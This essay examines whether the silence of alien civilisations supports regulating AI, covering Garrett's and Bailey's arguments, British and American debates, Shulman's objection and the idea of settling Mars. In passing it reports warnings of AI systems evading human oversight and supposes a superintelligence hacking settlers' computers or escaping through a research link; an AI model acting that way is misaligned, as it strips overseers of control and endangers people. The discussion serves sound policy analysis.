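Garrett's later papers on the silence do not call for regulation. In 2025 he mentions a moratorium only as something that might slow a civilisation's technology and so keep it detectable for longer. In 2026 he ends with "a call to broaden our strategy" for searching the sky. Both papers are about how to search, so the omission does not mean he has withdrawn his earlier call, and in the 2025 paper he still wonders whether human intelligence will survive to see the results. But if civilisations usually live on and merely become hard to detect, the silence is no longer evidence of a danger that regulation could prevent.

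### How the appeal reached the public

Garrett presented the 2024 argument to general readers in The Conversation, where he called his research "a wake-up call for humanity" to regulate AI, including military systems. He explained in more detail than in the paper why regulation would be difficult. Governments are reluctant to limit military AI because it gives them an advantage, he wrote, citing the war in Gaza as an example. He added that rogue organisations might ignore strict rules even if every country accepted them. Space.com republished the article in its opinion section and added a picture caption about Elon Musk's Starship rocket beside the passage on settling other planets.

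Garrett kept his "what if" in the popular version, but people who retell the argument can leave it out. On the newsletter site Substack, gcoleman86, in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the title of Garrett's paper "a statement", although it is a question, and adds that "Garrett's answer is yes". gcoleman86 also writes that physicists, philosophers and AI researchers are converging on the same terrifying explanation. One post doesn't show what the public believes, but anyone who relied on this one would not know that Garrett had assumed the civilisations existed.

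### What governments cite instead

No government, legislator or campaign seems to have based a call for AI regulation on alien silence. Bailey's essay for intelligence officials came closest, but it was not a statement of policy.

The British House of Lords is a good place to look for the argument because its members have debated proposals much like Bailey's. In July 2023, two months after the essay, Lord Fairfax of Cameron devoted a speech to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. He relied on warnings from leading researchers and on the lack of any agreed way to control a more intelligent machine, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). In January 2026 he opened another debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), by quoting a warning from the head of the security service MI5 about autonomous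 systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The quoted warning came from the sort of official Bailey was writing for, but it has nothing to do with space.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited only human precedents, including the treaty that bans chemical weapons and the British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Markham objected that a rogue state could hide an AI project more easily than a nuclear one. Garrett had raised similar difficulties. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped both Fairfax and Hunt, but nobody in Hunt's debate mentioned aliens.

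American legislators have also asked whether AI could destroy humanity, without drawing on astronomy. Newsday reports that at a congressional roundtable in 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many of those present were worried about Mythos, an AI model that its maker, Anthropic, had restricted because of its skill at hacking.

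On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), British prime minister Andy Burnham made the year's most prominent government appeal, calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He cited his talks with the heads of AI companies, a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and advice from the government's AI Security Institute. Bailey had wanted the United States to lead such an effort. In *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the Associated Press contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who had dismissed the need for international guardrails.

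The grounds for this appeal do not depend on whether alien civilisations exist. The institute's directors set them out in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). One is that AI is taking over the work of building better AI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter reports that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The directors also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They acknowledge that many of the figures come from the developers, and that they do not know when or how much progress will speed up. But a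 government can check such figures and change its policy when they change, whereas the absence of alien signals was the same in August as in February.

### The inference in six steps

Neither Bailey nor Garrett sets out the whole route from the silence to regulation. It seems to need these premises:

1. Many civilisations in our galaxy have reached our stage.
2. Hardly any of them went on to become visible from a distance.
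3. The usual reason is that advanced AI destroyed them and left nothing that spread.
4. AI will probably destroy us too, unless we do something about it.
5. Regulating AI would greatly improve our chances.
6. The improvement would be worth what regulation costs.

The argument's conclusion is that we should regulate AI quickly. Garrett assumes the first premise. Astronomers can directly test only the second, and their searches support it much better for large structures than for radio signals. The third is one of several possible explanations, since engineered disease and other causes would leave the same silence. If all three are true and we are a typical civilisation, the fourth is reasonable.

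Contrary to the argument, the silence may not even give us more reason to worry about AI. In the earlier example with four possible fates, it lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe from 35% to 33%. A government that thought regulation worthwhile at 35% would hardly change its mind at 33%.

Neither author offers astronomical evidence for the last two premises, and Garrett's remarks about enforcement count against the fifth. More seriously, the first three premises together are evidence that the fifth is false.

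### Those who saw it coming

Carl Shulman described this difficulty more than ten years before Bailey's essay, in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He begins with a story used by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he already knew their appointment was in Aleppo, and his forecast had allowed for the man's escape.

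Shulman applies this to a late filter. If almost all civilisations like ours fail, they almost never adopt a strategy that works. So if we adopt some strategy S to avoid the filter, our adopting it is strong evidence that it will fail. To expect success, we would have to think S very good on its merits and be very confident that hardly any other civilisation had tried it or anything as good. Shulman allows that few others might have done so if "some bizarre fluke" had made S possible for us. Knowing about the Great Filter is not such a fluke, because on Garrett's figures a hundred million civilisations could have learned of it from much the same silent sky.

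The objection can be put in numbers. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that adopt S, and s the fraction of those that survive and spread. Let q be the fraction of all civilisations at our stage that survive and spread, with or without S. Then

f × s ≤ q

since the civilisations that S saves cannot outnumber all the survivors. For even odds that none of Garrett's hundred million survived, q has to be about one in 144 million. If one civilisation in ten regulated its AI, regulation worked at most about once in 14 million attempts. For regulation to work half the time, no more than about one civilisation in 72 million can have tried it.

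Perhaps the others died because they never managed to regulate AI, as Garrett's pessimism suggests. Regulation could then be very effective wherever it exists. But if we are typical, f is also our own chance of achieving it. The probability that we both regulate AI and are saved by doing so is f times s, which has the same upper limit as before. So if regulation is very effective, we are unlikely to adopt it.

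### Replies to Shulman

Humanity may be unusual. Perhaps other species are more warlike, or invented computers before they had any experience of arms control. But on Garrett's figures, we would have to differ from almost all of a hundred million civilisations in a way that mattered. The reply also implies, strangely, that we should prefer policies hardly any other civilisation would think of, since regulation is an obvious response to a dangerous technology and many of them presumably thought of it.

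A small chance may still be worth taking. Shulman acknowledges that a civilisation facing a late filter might improve its odds, unlike the man in Damascus, who cannot escape whatever he does. If regulation raised our chance of survival a hundredfold, from one in 20 billion to one in 200 million, it would save on average about 40 of the eight billion people now alive. A moratorium that delayed one useful medicine could easily cause more deaths than that. If we also count future generations, using Bailey's figure of 10¹⁸ people for a humanity that spreads into space, the same improvement would save five billion lives on average. With a filter this strong, the case for regulation therefore depends almost entirely on including them.

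Someone who ignores the silence and thinks that AI is dangerous can argue for regulation much more easily. If regulation cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the people now alive, on average, which is two million times the benefit under the strong filter.

The best reply is to give up the strong filter. If most of the improbability lies in biology, few civilisations have reached our stage, and the silence is weak evidence of what they could have done. The table gives each civilisation's chance of surviving and spreading, assuming a 50% chance that none did. The last column assumes that one in ten regulated its AI.

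| Earlier civilisations at our stage | Chance that each survives and spreads | Highest success rate for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 144 million | 1 in 14 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 144 |
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | no limit |

With ten earlier civilisations, regulation could work most of the time. But the disappearance of ten civilisations can be explained without a deadly and universal technology, which greatly weakens Garrett's warning. The silence cannot both make AI look almost certain to destroy us and leave regulation a good chance of success, whichever number in the table is used.

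Another possible reply to Shulman's objection is that regulated civilisations might survive without spreading. Rules strict enough to stop dangerous AI might also prevent the automated industry needed to send machines to other stars, so a galaxy full of cautious civilisations could look empty. The objection would then apply only to our hopes of colonising space, but the silence would no longer be evidence that AI had killed anyone.

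In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Robin Hanson argues that the greatest obstacle still ahead of us is a stable world government that never lets colonists leave. He thinks a catastrophe is less likely to be the obstacle, because another civilisation could arise on Earth afterwards. Garrett and Hanson both argue from the lack of evidence of alien civilisations, but Garrett wants strict global rules for AI, while Hanson fears the sort of institution that could enforce them. A treaty on AI need not lead to a world government, any more than the ban on chemical weapons did. Hanson's explanation also requires nearly every such government to hold on to power for an extraordinarily long time.

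### Would another planet help?

Garrett also proposes settling other planets, which is a sensible precaution against some disasters. A nuclear war on Earth would not reach a self-sufficient town on Mars, and a journey of several months would give doctors time to notice an engineered virus among the passengers.

Leaving the Earth is much weaker protection against a superintelligence, which could travel too and would have at least as much reason to. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, an account of Sergey Ivliev's paper on quiet expansion, says that an AI would see a single planet as a single point of failure. Garrett wants people to leave the Earth for the same reason.

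The AI might not even have to travel to Mars, which a radio message can reach in about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. Settlers would depend on computers for air, water and power, and would presumably receive software from Earth. An AI that could break into those computers might kill the settlers. They could refuse all data from Earth, but only if they could already make and repair everything they needed. Garrett's idea of testing AI on another planet has a similar weakness, because researchers on Earth would need a link to study the results, and the AI might escape through it.

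Garrett expects superintelligence long before a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth, so a pause on AI that waited for the settlement might have to last for generations. The pause could also delay the settlement, because AI would help to build it. Hanson warns that even a successful settlement could endanger Earth, because the colonists' descendants might become strange and powerful enough to return and contest control of it.

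### A useful prompt or a liability

A more modest defence of the argument is that it could make people think about extinction at all. Bailey explains well why they don't. He says we judge an event by its description, so the thought of a child's terminal illness is terrible while the thought of human extinction hardly moves us, although extinction would kill the child too. Most of us know someone who has been seriously ill, but we know AI catastrophe only from films. An empty galaxy might make the possibility feel more real. Garrett similarly describes the search for extraterrestrial intelligence as a mirror in which humanity can examine its own future.

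This is partly right, since a person may begin to worry because of a poor argument and then find better ones. But campaigners already have other ways to get attention. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* starts with familiar stories about machines running out of control, then moves straight to the possibility that developers cannot reliably control real ones. Readers who look into that claim will find evidence about AI, whereas those who look into the alien silence will find a dispute about the origin of life.

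People who see through the weak argument from alien silence may dismiss the stronger arguments with it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or how often people come to take AI risk seriously because of the silence. But in 2012 forum members were already complaining that critics who refuted the filter argument thought they had also refuted the case for worrying about AI. A legislator who relied on the silence would invite the same mistake and tie the policy to a subject that has little to do with it. If astronomers found a thriving alien civilisation, the discovery would undermine the argument for regulation from silence without making AI any less dangerous.
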